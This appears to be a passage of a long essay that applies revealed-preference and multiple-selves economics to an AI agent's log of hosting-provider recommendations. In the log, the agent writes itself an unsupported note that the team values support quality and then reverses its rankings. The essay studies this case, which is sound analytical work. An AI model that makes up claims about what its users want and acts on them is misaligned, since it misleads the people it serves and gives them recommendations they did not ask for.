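Any two days of purchases fit this model, because the tester can divide Monday's prices at will. A longer record can refute it. Call Monday's bundle M and Tuesday's bundle T, and suppose the agent bought M the day before the record starts and then M, T, T, M. The order T, T, M, M would have involved the same transitions (M to M, M to T, T to T and T to M, once each), so $u$ gives both orders the same total. Now suppose Monday's prices held on the first day and Tuesday's on the third, so that on each of those days the agent paid 10 when the other bundle cost 8. The other order would have saved 4 with no loss of utility, so no habit of this kind can explain the agent's choice.

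When Auer applied the full test to households' cereal purchases, allowing for habits made some households' choices rationalizable and generally moved efficiency scores closer to 1. Some of that improvement is automatic, since the habit model includes the model without habits as a special case.

### Fixed tastes and a growing stock

George Stigler and Gary Becker, in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977), argued that economists shouldn't explain behaviour by changes in taste at all. In their account, people want things like the enjoyment of music, which they produce from recordings, time and a skill they have built up by listening. Someone who listens more as the years go by doesn't have to like music more than before. An hour of listening now yields more of what they always wanted. In symbols, the person has a fixed utility $U(Z_t)$, and

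$$Z_t = f(x_t, K_t),$$

where $x_t$ is what they buy or do and $K_t$ is the stock left by their past choices.

If the stock depends only on the previous period's purchases, then $U(f(x_t, K_t))$ is a function of $x_t$ and $x_{t-1}$, just like a habit model, and both accounts fit the same purchases. To choose between them, a tester has to measure what the purchases produce. Suppose an agent spent its early steps learning provider B's control panel and then began to choose B. If it now sets up a server on B in fewer steps than before, its past choices built a useful stock, which explains the switch without a change of taste.

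The note about support quality doesn't work like this, because it doesn't make B any better at serving the team. Stigler and Becker's stock changes what an option yields, while a bare record may change only the model's answer. So we can't simply treat the model's weights as the fixed tastes and the context as the stock, even though the weights stay the same while the context grows. If any text that shifts a choice counted as a stock, tastes would be fixed by definition and the account could not be wrong.

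### A changed preference or a changed belief

The note says that the team seems to value support quality, which is a claim about the team. The agent may want the same thing throughout, namely to recommend what suits the team, and may only have changed its mind about what that is. Suppose a provider's value to the agent depends on what the team cares about:

| Provider | If the team cares about price | If the team cares about support |
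|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 5 |

An agent that gives support a 20% chance values A at 4.8, B at 4.4 and C at 3.4, so it ranks them A, B, C. At 80% the values are 1.2, 5.6 and 4.6, and the ranking is B, C, A. These are the rankings before and after the note, although no number in the table has changed. A change of preference would explain them equally well. If the agent kept the 20% estimate but began to value good support for its own sake, adding 3 to both B and C, it would also rank the options B, C, A.

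The two explanations imply different choices if somebody tells the agent that the team cares only about price and the agent believes it. An agent whose belief had changed would go back to A, which is worth 6 to it, against 4 for B. An agent that had come to value support for its own sake would still pick B, which is now worth 7 to it.

Duraj (2018), in *Dynamic Random Subjective Expected Utility*, studies the same problem with richer data. An employer who hires more applicants from one group may expect better work from them, or may simply prefer them. Duraj assumes the analyst sees the employer's choices from many menus and how the work turned out. The paper gives conditions under which the analyst can use such data to distinguish a mistaken belief from a preference. The hosting log contains only three pairs and no information about what the team turned out to want.

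In *Dynamic Random Utility*, Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019) analyse a chooser who has fixed tastes but doesn't know them yet. If such a chooser learns correctly, its estimate of an option's value can't drift in a predictable direction, because it would already have allowed for any change it could predict. So if notes like this one raised the agent's estimate of B on average over many episodes, correct learning couldn't be the explanation. In the log, the agent had read nothing new when it wrote the note. If its belief changed, the fault lies in how it formed the belief, and a consistency test that reports unstable preferences misidentifies that fault.

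### Revealing a preference or creating one

Suppose that agents that pick A early in an episode also tend to pick A later. The early pick may have made them favour A, or it may only have revealed that they favoured A all along. Economists have the same problem when they study voters. Before the 2020 election, Frick and colleagues expected a person's chance of voting Republican that year to depend on their 2016 vote, because political preferences tend to last. The two votes would be correlated even if the first had no effect on the second.

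In the *dynamic random utility* model, each chooser has a utility $U_t$ that may change over time, but not because of its own choices. The analyst can't see $U_t$, so the choices look random. Earlier choices help to predict later ones only because they carry information about tastes that persist.

With only two choices per episode, lasting differences between episodes can produce exactly the same pattern as an effect of the past choice. If half of all episodes have a lasting leaning towards A and pick it 90% of the time, while the other half lean towards B and pick A 10% of the time, then 82% of the episodes that pick A first will pick it again. The first two choices follow the same pattern if every agent starts with even odds and then repeats its previous pick 82% of the time, but the probabilities for the third choice differ.

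| Earlier picks | Chance of A next, with lasting leanings | Chance of A next, if the last pick matters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 82% | 82% |
| A, A | 89% | 82% |
| B, A | 50% | 82% |

Real choosers may have lasting tastes and also react to their past choices. Dano, Honoré and Weidner (2026), in *Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models*, separate the two in data on repeated choices from one menu, such as households' purchases of soft drinks. In the simplest version, the utility of option $q$ is the sum of a lasting taste for $q$, a bonus $\gamma_q$ if $q$ was also the previous choice, the effect of things like price, and a random term. Reordering the choices doesn't change the total contribution of the lasting tastes. Dano and colleagues use this to derive equations that don't contain those tastes, however they vary between households, and then estimate $\gamma_q$ from the equations. They need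 at least three choices after the first.

Their assumption about chance suits language models unusually well because it makes the choice probabilities follow the logit formula, which the software also uses when a model answers with a single letter. Their other assumptions, that lasting tastes stay fixed and that the random terms are independent from one choice to the next, are less safe. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (2026) explains that if stable differences between choosers are the only source of persistence, the order of choices made in the same circumstances should not matter. When order does matter, researchers can reject that model, but they can't tell from the data whether past choices had an effect, the random influences persisted, or the choosers changed for some other reason.

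Turansick proposes comparing agents that picked A from {A, B} with agents that picked A from {A, B, C}. If later choices depend on the past only through the pick, the two groups should choose alike afterwards. If picks also reveal the agents' underlying preferences, the second group may differ, because its members also turned down C. For a language model, a difference wouldn't settle the matter, because the larger menu stays in the context and could itself affect later choices. Buchanan and Foster found that an inferior extra option can shift a model's choice probabilities even in a fresh context.

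*Stochastic Choice with Distribution-Dependent Preferences* (Pramanik, 2026) proves when a model in which behaviour changes preferences can be told apart from one in which behaviour only reveals them. Pramanik starts from the estimate that an observer would form of people's current tastes after watching their behaviour. In dynamic random utility this estimate is only the observer's summary, but Pramanik lets it affect the tastes themselves. For example, investors who see a lot of trading in risky assets may infer that the market is confident and become keener on risk.

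The theorem assumes that the menus are varied enough for any relevant difference in tastes to show up in somebody's choices. A model with feedback then gives the same choice probabilities as some model without feedback, where behaviour only reveals preferences, if and only if two conditions hold. First, changing the estimate while holding actual tastes fixed must not reverse anyone's ranking, except in a group of negligible size. Second, changing the course of the estimate over time must not alter how tastes develop.

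"All" includes probabilities that an ordinary record doesn't contain. To check the first condition, an analyst needs to know what cautious investors would choose if everything indicated a confident market. But the estimate of investors' tastes comes from their own behaviour, so in the record it always matches the actual distribution of those tastes. Pramanik's result, which is still a preprint, therefore can't be used to determine the answer from a log. The feedback also runs through an estimate of a whole population's tastes, which is very different from one agent reading "I chose A".

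### What fixed weights make possible

With a language model, an experimenter can create combinations that an ordinary log lacks. A voter's lasting leaning is in a brain that nobody can copy or reset. A model's weights are the same in every episode, so they can't explain why one episode leans towards A and another towards B. If a leaning differs between episodes and lasts from one step to the next, it must sit in the context or in the outside world. (Software often stores intermediate calculations to save time, but the weights and the text determine those too.)

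Suppose a tester reruns a step from the same context and state of the world, and random sampling gives A in one run and B in the other. The runs were identical before the pick, so the pick can't reflect an earlier difference between them. If the agent's later choices differ between the runs by more than chance explains, something in the output of that step must have caused the difference. Researchers can't make this comparison with voters, because two voters are never identical before they vote.

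The output of a step usually contains more than a pick, though. The agent may write "low price matters most here" and then pick A. That sentence could cause both the pick and the later choices, in which case the pick only reflects a leaning that formed a few words earlier. The leaning may also come from outside the agent, for instance if one user mentioned a tight budget and another didn't. In both cases the experimenter can change the recorded pick from "A" to "B" and leave the rest of the context the same. If later choices shift towards B, the recorded pick itself influences them. If they stay with A, the leaning probably came from the rest of the context, although the agent might also have dismissed the changed pick as a slip because it contradicts the stated reason.

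Hidden reasoning makes this harder. If the experimenter changes the visible pick to B, an encrypted argument for A may remain in the context, and the later choices could follow that argument. Removing the reasoning along with the pick changes two things at once, but it is the only way to make the edit on models covered by Anthropic's rule on preserved thinking. The experimenter can avoid this problem by using a model whose reasoning is readable and editable, or one that answers without reasoning. Because the weights are fixed, an experimenter can in principle tell whether a choice reveals a preference or creates one, but only by controlling everything that passes between steps.

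### Whether any reversal could count as a change of preference

The obvious objection to the first reading is that it can fit any series of choices. An agent that picks A, then B, then A again might have changed its preferences twice. Kashaev and Aguiar (2022), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Dynamic Random Utility Models*, agree that if utility may change freely over time, no single series of choices can contradict the model.

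They show that data on many choosers restore testable restrictions, provided that how preferences change doesn't depend on the menus the choosers face. For an agent, repeated episodes can serve as the many choosers. Suppose the agent chooses twice from {A, B}, and 30% of episodes contain A followed by B. If the tester adds C to the second menu, that share may fall, because the agent will now choose C in some episodes, but it can't rise above 30%. A rise would refute every account on which the agent maximizes whatever preferences it has at each step, however often they change. Some models react to irrelevant options even in a fresh context, so a tester would need to measure that effect before attributing a rise to the episode's history.

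This test allows almost any rule for how the preferences change. Defenders of the first reading can answer the objection more fully by stating the rule in advance and requiring it to hold in every episode. For the hosting log, the rule might be that A drops to last place once the context contains a note in favour of support. The agent should then rank the providers B, C, A from the start if the note comes before choice 1, and keep to A, B, C through both rounds if there is no note. If the note comes after choice 4, the break should come there too. A rule based only on the number of choices made so far would predict a break after choice 3 in every case.

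Even a correct rule for how preferences change doesn't make the ordinary tests suitable. Turansick (2023) shows in *Intertemporal Aggregation of Choice Data with Consumption Dependent Preferences* that if preferences depend on past consumption, repeated choices can fail the standard axioms of random utility even though the chooser is rational each time. Kashaev and Aguiar likewise find that an analyst who pools choices from different periods can reject their model when it is true.

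### The verdict on the six choices

On the first reading, the tester was right to attribute all six choices to one chooser but wrong to test them with WARP, which assumes a fixed ranking. Each half of the log fits a ranking, and the agent never abandoned a plan, so the reversals don't show that it was inconsistent at any step.

The log rules out some versions of this reading. A habit based only on the previous pick doesn't explain choices 3 and 6, unless the agent was planning ahead. A rule based on the note fits all six choices, but so would many other rules written after seeing the log. If the note rule also predicted choices in new episodes, the agent would count as a single chooser with a stable rule for changing its preferences, even if an unsupported note is a poor reason to change them. If the agent went back to A on hearing that the team cares only about price, the tester should conclude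 that its belief had changed, not its preferences.

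## The second reading: the agent faced different options

On the second reading, the agent had one ranking throughout and the options changed. "B after having chosen A" is a different option from "B", so choices 1 and 4 in the hosting log came from different menus, even though the tester wrote "A, B" beside both. WARP forbids a reversal only between two options that were available on both occasions. If the two halves of the log share no options, the agent can't have violated WARP.

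Each option is now a pair $(x, h)$, a provider $x$ together with the history $h$ in which the agent recommends it, and one ordering covers all the pairs. Any choices that fit the first reading also fit this one. If A ranks above B after history $h$ on the first reading, $(A, h)$ ranks above $(B, h)$ on the second. We therefore can't tell from the log which reading is right. That depends on whether the history makes a difference to what the agent is choosing.

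### Cases where the options did change

Sometimes the agent's options have plainly changed between one choice and the next. Suppose a server with A is worth \$100 to the team and costs \$20 to set up, while a server with B is worth \$110 and costs \$40 to set up. A is the better choice, with a net value of \$80 against \$70. If the agent then pays B's setup fee to run a test, choosing B now yields \$110, while choosing A still yields \$80. The agent can therefore switch to B without any change in its preferences.

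A deleted file changes the agent's options more drastically. Suppose an agent prefers restoring a backup to rebuilding a database, but deletes the backup by mistake and then rebuilds. It hasn't reversed its preference, because it could no longer restore anything.

The menu can also carry information. In an example by Luce and Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when a restaurant offers steak and chicken, but orders steak when the menu also lists frog's legs. Demuynck (2010), in *The computational complexity of boundedly rational choice behavior*, gives the usual explanation that frog's legs are hard to prepare, so a restaurant that serves them probably has a skilled chef who can be trusted with steak tartare. Similarly, if an agent's list of hosting providers includes one that sells only to hospitals, the agent may infer that the team handles patient records and recommend a more secure provider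 than it would have chosen from a list without that provider.

Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, distinguish the restaurant case from cases where the chooser's own standards refer to the menu. The restaurant customer cares about the quality of the steak, which we can describe without mentioning the menu. We can treat the steak as a gamble whose odds improve when frog's legs are available. A polite guest, however, takes a pear when the fruit tray holds several pears and one apple, but would take an apple if there were two, because it is rude to take the last fruit of its kind. We can't describe an apple as "the last apple" without referring to what else was on the tray. Both people violate WARP if we describe their options only as dishes or fruit, but neither seems irrational.

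### Why the choices alone can't settle it

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. He called the idea of purely internal consistency "essentially confused".

Bhattacharyya and colleagues reconstruct his argument from the fruit tray. If we know only which fruit the guest took, the guest's choices break the axiom. Once we learn that the guest also cares about manners, they look sensible. So whether the axiom is a reasonable demand on those choices depends on what the guest cares about, which we can't tell from the choices.

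An economist could reply that the guest satisfies the axiom if we treat "an apple" and "the last apple" as different options. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, accept that a model which leaves out the chooser's motives needs correcting, even if the choices pass the test. But Bhattacharyya and colleagues point out that redescribing the options doesn't answer Sen, because we have to know about the guest's manners before we can do it.

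Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, instead respond to Sen by leaving the options as they are and building the norm into the test. In effect, they remove from each menu whatever the norm forbids and check the choices against the options that remain. This would work on the hosting log if the note is treated as a rule against recommending A whenever the list includes another provider. Choice 4 would then have only B left and choice 6 only C, and the ordering A, B, C would explain all six choices.

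But a tester could do this to any log by supposing that some norm forbade every option the agent rejected, so the tester needs separate evidence for the norm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also object that the method assumes people never break the norm. Someone who loves mangoes and hasn't eaten one for five years might take the last mango on the tray and put up with being thought rude.

A failed consistency test therefore shows that at least one of two assumptions is false: that the tester described the options as the chooser sees them, or that the chooser is consistent over options described that way. The test can't show which. With a language-model agent, the tester can also read the agent's instructions, which are useful outside evidence. If the agent is instructed to choose the provider that best suits the team, it isn't instructed to care what its own notes contain.

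Still, the instructions state what the user wants, and the agent may be responding to something else. Rubinstein and Salant point out in *Revealed Preference* that a chooser's view of an object need not be objective. One person may think of a red triangle as a triangle, and another as a red object. Similarly, the agent may have treated A as "the cheap one" before writing its note and as "the provider with poor support" afterwards. But if we always accept the chooser's own description, it is hard to see how anyone could fail the test.

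### How finely to describe an option

The philosopher John Broome raised this worry in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Filipović retells Broome's example of Maurice in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (2024). Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. Yet he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. We can remove this cycle of preferences by splitting "home" into two options, one that involves cowardice and one that doesn't. Maurice then ranks home without cowardice first, followed by Rome, mountaineering and home with cowardice.

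Maurice's explanation makes sense, but redescribing the options in the same way also works for people whose explanations don't. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, who wants only a high return but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. His only explanation is that he dislikes Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen. If we count "Fiat rather than Renault" and "Fiat rather than Volkswagen" as different options, his preferences become transitive too. Without some limit on such descriptions, nobody's preferences could be intransitive, and the axiom would rule nothing out.

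Bhattacharyya and colleagues show formally that if the description of every option includes the menu it came from, violating WARP or any of the stronger axioms is logically impossible. Options in an agent's log are even easier to redescribe this way, because the context grows at every step. If we write the step number into each option, the hosting log contains twelve options, and none appears in more than one menu.

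Intermediate descriptions are also possible. Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a general framework in which the tester decides when choosing an option from one menu counts as the same as choosing it from another. They prove that a finer description never turns a pass into a failure, though it can turn a failure into a pass. A tester who refines the description every time a log fails will therefore eventually get a pass.

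For the hosting log, the obvious intermediate description distinguishes recommendations only by whether they came before or after the note. This gives six options. The ordering must rank the three early ones A, B, C and the three late ones B, C, A, but the log doesn't determine how to merge the two lists, so twenty orderings fit. Even so, no ordering would fit if the agent had gone back to A over B at a seventh choice, with the note still in its context.

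Under Broome's own limit, we may treat two options as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. In a second version, we may split the options as we like, but rationality requires indifference between any two that don't differ in such a way. Both versions have the same effect. If staying at home is cowardly when Maurice could have gone climbing, he has a reason to rank the two ways of staying at home differently. Herb has no such reason, because the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on what else he could have bought, so his preferences still form a cycle. The limit makes the test depend on a judgment about which preferences are reasonable, which is the kind of outside reference that Sen thought unavoidable.

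Filipović objects that such judgments are hard to make without circular reasoning. Suppose Maurice would watch a documentary about mountains at home, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a different option, we need to know whether it can rationally matter to him, which the rule was supposed to tell us. Filipović suggests giving up fine descriptions and accepting that axioms such as transitivity don't apply to every kind of choice.

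Another philosopher, James Dreier, proposed asking the chooser about his preferences. According to Mamou's *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (2018), Dreier would accept Maurice's preferences if Maurice cares about how mountaineering relates to the particular alternative of staying at home, but would consider him irrational if he simply hadn't noticed the cycle. Dreier also proposed a more exact check by asking whether Maurice would prefer home, as it is when the alternative is Rome, to mountaineering. Mamou responds with the example of a woman who has the same cycle for a different reason. Staying at home appeals to her especially when the alternative is Rome, because going there would make her homesick. She may fail Dreier's check even though her preferences seem just as reasonable as Maurice's.

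### Whether a bare record makes a new option

The note is only a record, so the team, the prices and the servers are the same with or without it. By Broome's test, recommending A is therefore the same option in both halves of the log, unless it can be rational to care about the note itself.

A note can change the agent's options if somebody else reads it. A user who has just read that support quality matters will wonder why the agent recommends the provider with the worst support, so it may be better to make a recommendation that needs no explanation. In that case, the options differ because of what the user has read, so a note in a private file that nobody opens would not change them.

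A chooser might also value standing by what it has said, as people often do, and this isn't obviously irrational. But in the hosting log, the agent had already recommended A over B and A over C before it wrote the note. If the agent had this value, those two recommendations would count in favour of A, so the value alone wouldn't explain why the agent abandoned A.

The case for splitting the option is strongest if the note is evidence of what the team wants, as it would be if it were all that remained of an email in which the team asked for good support. Recommending A is then a gamble with worse odds than before, because the team is less likely to care mainly about price. Preferring the better odds is rational, so under Broome's test we can treat the two gambles as different options, just as we can treat steak as a different option when the restaurant also serves frog's legs.

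This is also the changed-belief explanation in different terms. A tester who describes the options as providers would say the agent's estimate of A changed, while one who describes them as gambles would say A became a different gamble. Neither description settles whether the new odds were reasonable. In the hosting log they weren't, because nothing supported the note.

Dreier's test is more lenient, because it would allow the split if the agent cared about the note for any reason of its own. But it is harder to apply to a language model than to Maurice, because an agent that wrote an unsupported note about the team's priorities could just as easily produce an unsupported reason for caring about the note.

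### Choices with frames

If the note isn't part of the option, a tester still has to record it, because it affects the choice. Salant and Rubinstein's *(A, f): Choice with Frames* (2008) offers a way to do this, using pairs $(S, f)$ as data. Here $S$ is a menu and $f$ is a *frame*, which is observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but affects the choice. Examples include the order of names on a ballot, the option that an online shop selects by default, and the letter attached to a portfolio, which strongly affected the models that Buchanan and Foster tested.

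Some of what accompanies a menu belongs in the description of the options and isn't a frame. Salant and Rubinstein give the example of a matchmaker who chooses a husband for a particular woman from a set of men. The woman's identity affects the choice, but it belongs in the description of the option because a rational matchmaker would regard the same man matched with two different women as two different outcomes. This is close to Broome's test, but stated in terms of what to leave out of an option's description, since whatever can't rationally matter to the choice becomes a frame.

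By that standard, the unsupported note is a frame, and the second reading is wrong about the hosting log as it stands. The table shows what the tester can learn from the log when the frame is recorded and when it isn't.

| Menu | Pick without the note | Pick with the note | Picks if the tester ignores the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | A | B | A or B |
| B, C | B | B | B |
| A, C | A | C | A or C |

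When the tester records the frame, the agent has a clear ranking in each column. Without the frame, the tester learns only that the agent prefers B to C. The last column fits a chooser who can't compare A with the other two, even though the agent had a definite view of A at every step.

Salant and Rubinstein show that ignoring the frame can lose even more information. In one of their examples, a chooser gives each option a weight and multiplies it by the number of advertisements for that option. Any option could win with enough advertising, so a record of choices that omits the advertisements reveals nothing about the weights. Testers of language-model agents may face this problem when the context includes hidden reasoning, because they can't record that part of the frame.

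The agent wrote the note itself, whereas a voter doesn't set the ballot's order. *Decisions with Endogenous Frames* compares these two kinds of frame and argues that frames matter for the chooser's welfare even though the chooser can't alter them at the moment of choice. The note was likewise already in the context by choice 4. Whether the agent should have written it earlier doesn't affect whether it is part of the options at choice 4.

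### An agent that misreads the menu

The options might also stay the same while the agent's understanding of them changes. Kops and Tsakas (2026), in *Choice via AI*, model an AI agent that interprets a menu $S$ as a possibly different set $I(S)$, which may omit some of the listed options or add others. The agent then picks the member of $I(S)$ that ranks highest in a stable, strict preference ordering. For instance, a user who asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization may get one from a political science journal, because the agent defines economics more broadly than the user does.

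Kops and Tsakas impose one restriction on the interpretation, which they call *monotonicity*:

$$S \subseteq T \quad \Rightarrow \quad I(S) \subseteq I(T).$$

In other words, if the agent considers an option when it reads a short list, it also considers that option when it reads a longer list that includes the short one. The tester can then infer preferences without seeing the interpretation. Suppose the agent picks $y$ from $S$ and $x$ from the longer list $T$. It must have considered $y$ when it read $S$, so it also considered $y$ when it read $T$. Since it picked $x$ anyway, it prefers $x$ to $y$.

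They prove that choices fit the model if and only if the preferences inferred in this way never form a loop, a condition they call *No Shifted Cycles*. For example, an agent that picks A from {A, B} and B from {A, B, C} violates WARP but can still fit the model, because it may not have considered B in the shorter list. But if it also recommends B when B is the only provider listed, then it did consider B alongside A, and it preferred A. Its choice from all three providers implies that it prefers B to A, so no monotonic interpretation can explain this agent.

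The one-item list makes such a difference because, under monotonicity, an agent that recommends each provider when it is the only one listed must also consider every provider on every longer list. Kops and Tsakas prove a related result that if the interpretation is monotonic and never adds options from outside the list, the model is equivalent to WARP. If the interpretation stays within the list but need not be monotonic, any choices from the list fit the model, and they reveal nothing about the agent's preferences.

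The published model assumes one answer per menu, so it can't describe the hosting log, in which the agent gives two answers to "A, B". But we can extend it by letting the note change the interpretation while the ranking stays fixed. Two extra questions would test this extension. The tester asks for a recommendation from a list containing only B before the note, and from a list containing only A after it. If the agent recommends the listed provider both times, it must have considered both A and B at choices 1 and 4. It therefore preferred A at choice 1 and B at choice 4, which no fixed ranking allows.

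However, an agent that fails may still have had a sensible way of reading the request. The note may lead it to drop A only when the list includes a provider with better support. People often make shortlists this way, but it violates monotonicity, because the agent considers A when it is alone and ignores it when that provider is added. The restaurant customer also has good reasons for her choices, but she violates No Shifted Cycles if she orders steak when it is the only dish, chicken when there is also chicken, and steak again when frog's legs are added.

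### The verdict on the log, and its cost

On the second reading, the six choices satisfy WARP, and the tester mistakenly gave different options the same names. This would be right if a user had read the note, or if the note preserved evidence that the agent had lost. But in the log as described, the note was private and nothing supported it, so recommending A was the same option before and after the note. The second reading is therefore wrong for this log, and the tester still has to explain the reversals in some other way.

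Even where the verdict is right, it makes consistency harder to test. A tester who distinguishes options by whether they came before or after the note can still check each half of the log. But no menu contains options from both halves, so the tester can't tell from the log whether the agent was consistent across the note. If every step has its own options, even an agent that chose at random would pass the test.

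Bhattacharyya and colleagues conclude that an observer can never be certain that a chooser is incoherent, because the description of the options might have missed something the chooser cares about. The observer can say only that the choices are incoherent if the description is correct and complete. That claim is informative only if the observer settles the description before looking at the choices. Otherwise the observer can explain away every reversal by splitting an option, until no two menus overlap and coherence can no longer be tested.

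## Models of a person as a sequence of selves

On the third reading, different choosers, each with a consistent ranking, made the choices before and after the note in the hosting log. Economists have described people in much the same way since the 1950s, mostly to explain why people abandon their plans. In their models, a *self* is the decision-maker at one time, with its own preferences over the whole course of events. For example, Sunday's self wants to go running on Monday morning, but Monday's self wants to stay in bed.

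### Why a good plan may not last

Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who makes the best possible plan today will still follow it later, if everything turns out as expected. His consumer has a fixed stock to use up between time 0 and time $T$. At time $\tau$, the consumer values a path of consumption $C$ at

$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\, u[C(t), t]\, dt,$$

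where $u$ is the enjoyment at time $t$ and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far away $t$ is. As the present moves forward, $u$ stays the same but the weights shift.

Strotz distinguished between valuing something because of its date and valuing it because of how soon it will come. Someone may look forward to champagne on 26 September because it is their birthday, and that reason is as good in January as in August. But if the champagne matters more in August only because the day is closer, the person's preferences about September have changed.

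A plan lasts if the relative weight of any two future dates stays the same as both approach, so that $\lambda(t_2-\tau)/\lambda(t_1-\tau)$ doesn't depend on $\tau$. This requires $\lambda(t) = k^t$ for some constant $k$, which means discounting at a constant rate. Strotz calls this the harmony case. With any other weights, people who reconsider their plans will generally depart from them. He didn't think they should keep to a plan because it was once best if it no longer is, but he did think a rational person would foresee the conflict and prepare for it.

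Economists call it *time inconsistency* when a person abandons an earlier plan because their preferences have changed, though they have learned nothing new. An agent that plans to recommend A, runs a speed test and then recommends B is not time-inconsistent, because the test gave it a new reason to change its plan.

### A formula for impatience

The formula that most economists now use comes from a paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak (1968) about generations. Each generation in their model cares about its descendants but gives itself extra weight, so the original "selves" really were different people. David Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), applied the same formula to conflicts within one consumer. If we leave out uncertainty, the self at time $t$ values a stream of consumption at

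$$U_t = u(c_t) + \beta \sum_{\tau=1}^{T-t} \delta^\tau u(c_{t+\tau}).$$

The factor $\delta$ discounts each further period at a constant rate, while $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the value of everything after the present. The weights are therefore 1, $\beta\delta$, $\beta\delta^2$ and so on. Laibson calls this *quasi-hyperbolic* discounting because it approximates the hyperbolic curves that psychologists had fitted to the choices of animals and people. Those curves fall steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. If $\beta$ were 1, the model would reduce to the harmony case.

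Suppose that $\beta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 1$, and that a person can have either 100 at time 1 or 150 at time 2.

| Seen from | 100 at time 1 | 150 at time 2 | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time 0 | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Time 1 | 100 | 90 | 100 |

At time 0 both rewards lie in the future, so $\beta$ reduces both and the person prefers the larger one. At time 1 the 100 is immediate and keeps its full value. The offers are the same and the person has learned nothing, but the preference has reversed.

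### The naive, the sophisticated and the committed

Strotz described three ways of dealing with such a conflict, which He and Zhou (2021) set out side by side in *Who Are I*. A *naive* self expects later selves to follow its plan, so it intends to wait for the 150, but the next self takes the 100. A *sophisticated* self predicts what later selves will do and chooses accordingly. A *committed* person decides at time 0 and makes the decision binding, for instance by having someone lock the 100 away.

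If there is nothing to decide at time 0, the naive person and the sophisticated person both end up with 100, and only their expectations differ. They act differently if they can also take 70 at time 0 and give up the later choice. The self at time 0 values the immediate 70 at 70, the later 100 at 60 and the later 150 at 90.

| Person | At time 0 | At time 1 | Receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines 70, expecting 150 | Takes 100 | 100 |
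| Sophisticated | Takes 70, foreseeing that the next self would take 100 | | 70 |
| Committed | Declines 70 and rules out the 100 | Has to wait | 150 |

The sophisticated person gets the least money. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin (1999) found that this can happen more generally when the reward is immediate, because people who foresee their own impatience may act too early if they don't trust themselves to wait. But the sophisticated person's first self was not foolish to take the 70, since it could not get the 150 and valued 70 now above 100 later. According to He and Zhou, it is hard, and perhaps meaningless, to say which type does best, because no single standard applies to all the selves.

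A person can commit only if some means of commitment is available, and a sophisticated person would give something up to have one. In this example, the self at time 0 would give up anything less than 20 to secure the 150, because that is the difference between 90 and 70. A naive self would give up nothing to prevent something it doesn't expect. Strotz admitted that he had his own salary spread over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. In Laibson's model, consumers commit themselves by holding assets that take one period to sell, and he notes that over two-thirds of American households' domestic assets in 1994 were hard to turn into cash.

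### Equilibrium among selves

To predict what sophisticated people do, economists treat the selves as players in a game, an approach that Laibson credits to Pollak, Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari, among others. Each self makes its move once. Its strategy $s_t$ states what it will do after every possible history $h$. The strategies form an *equilibrium among selves* if, for every time $t$ and every history $h$,

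$$s_t(h) \in \arg\max_{a}\ U_t(a, s_{t+1}, \dots, s_T \mid h).$$

In words, no self can do better, according to its own preferences, by choosing a different action $a$ if the later selves follow their strategies. The condition also covers histories that never occur, because a self has to know what would happen if it acted differently.

When the number of periods is finite, we can find an equilibrium by working backward from the last one. In the example, the self at time 1 would take the 100, which the self at time 0 values at only 60, so the self at time 0 takes the 70. The same happens if the offer at time 1 is 91, because the self at time 1 values waiting at only 90. But if that offer is 89, the self at time 1 would wait for the 150. The self at time 0 values the 150 at 90, so it declines the 70. Lowering the offer at time 1 from 91 to 89 therefore changes the outcome from 70 at time 0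 to 150 at time 2.

Laibson found similar jumps in his savings model. A small change in circumstances can alter what an early self expects of a later one, so behaviour can change abruptly even when no one's preferences do.

### Why the same formula can describe one chooser or many

The third reading can assign each of the first reading's rankings, one ranking $\succ_h$ for each history $h$, to a separate self that chooses after $h$. The two readings can therefore fit the same log equally well, and without restrictions both can fit any log. A useful test of the third reading has to limit the number of selves.

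The readings differ first over whose aims count. If the person in the example takes the 100, the self at time 0 regards this as a loss of 30, and the self at time 1 regards it as a gain of 10. Someone who thinks that one person changed their preferences can say that the new preferences replaced the old, so the person got what they wanted. If there are two selves, the first self's preferences still count, and the second self acted against them. Some economists judge the outcome by setting $\beta$ to 1, which favours waiting. They side with the self at time 0 on the grounds that it cares about the person's life as a whole.

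The single-chooser and sequence-of-selves views also differ over whether an earlier plan binds. If one chooser made the plan, dropping it for no reason looks like a fault, because the chooser is abandoning its own decision. A plan that one self makes for another is more like a request, which the later self can ignore unless the earlier self has made that impossible. Strotz reached the same conclusion while writing about a single individual, whose present preferences determine whether the plan is followed.

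The hosting log contains no plan, but the model of selves can still be applied to the step that wrote the note. A step that still ranked A first, cared about the later recommendations and foresaw the note's effect on them would not have written the note. So the step may have been naive about that effect or indifferent to what later steps recommended, or it may already have come to prefer B. The six picks fit all three explanations.

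### How far an agent's steps resemble selves

Strotz's selves differ only in when they live. An agent's steps share the same weights but have different contexts, so a step's place in time can affect its choice only if the context includes it. An agent can therefore show something like the effect of $\beta$ only if its context contains information about how near a reward is, such as a message that 19 of 20 minutes have passed.

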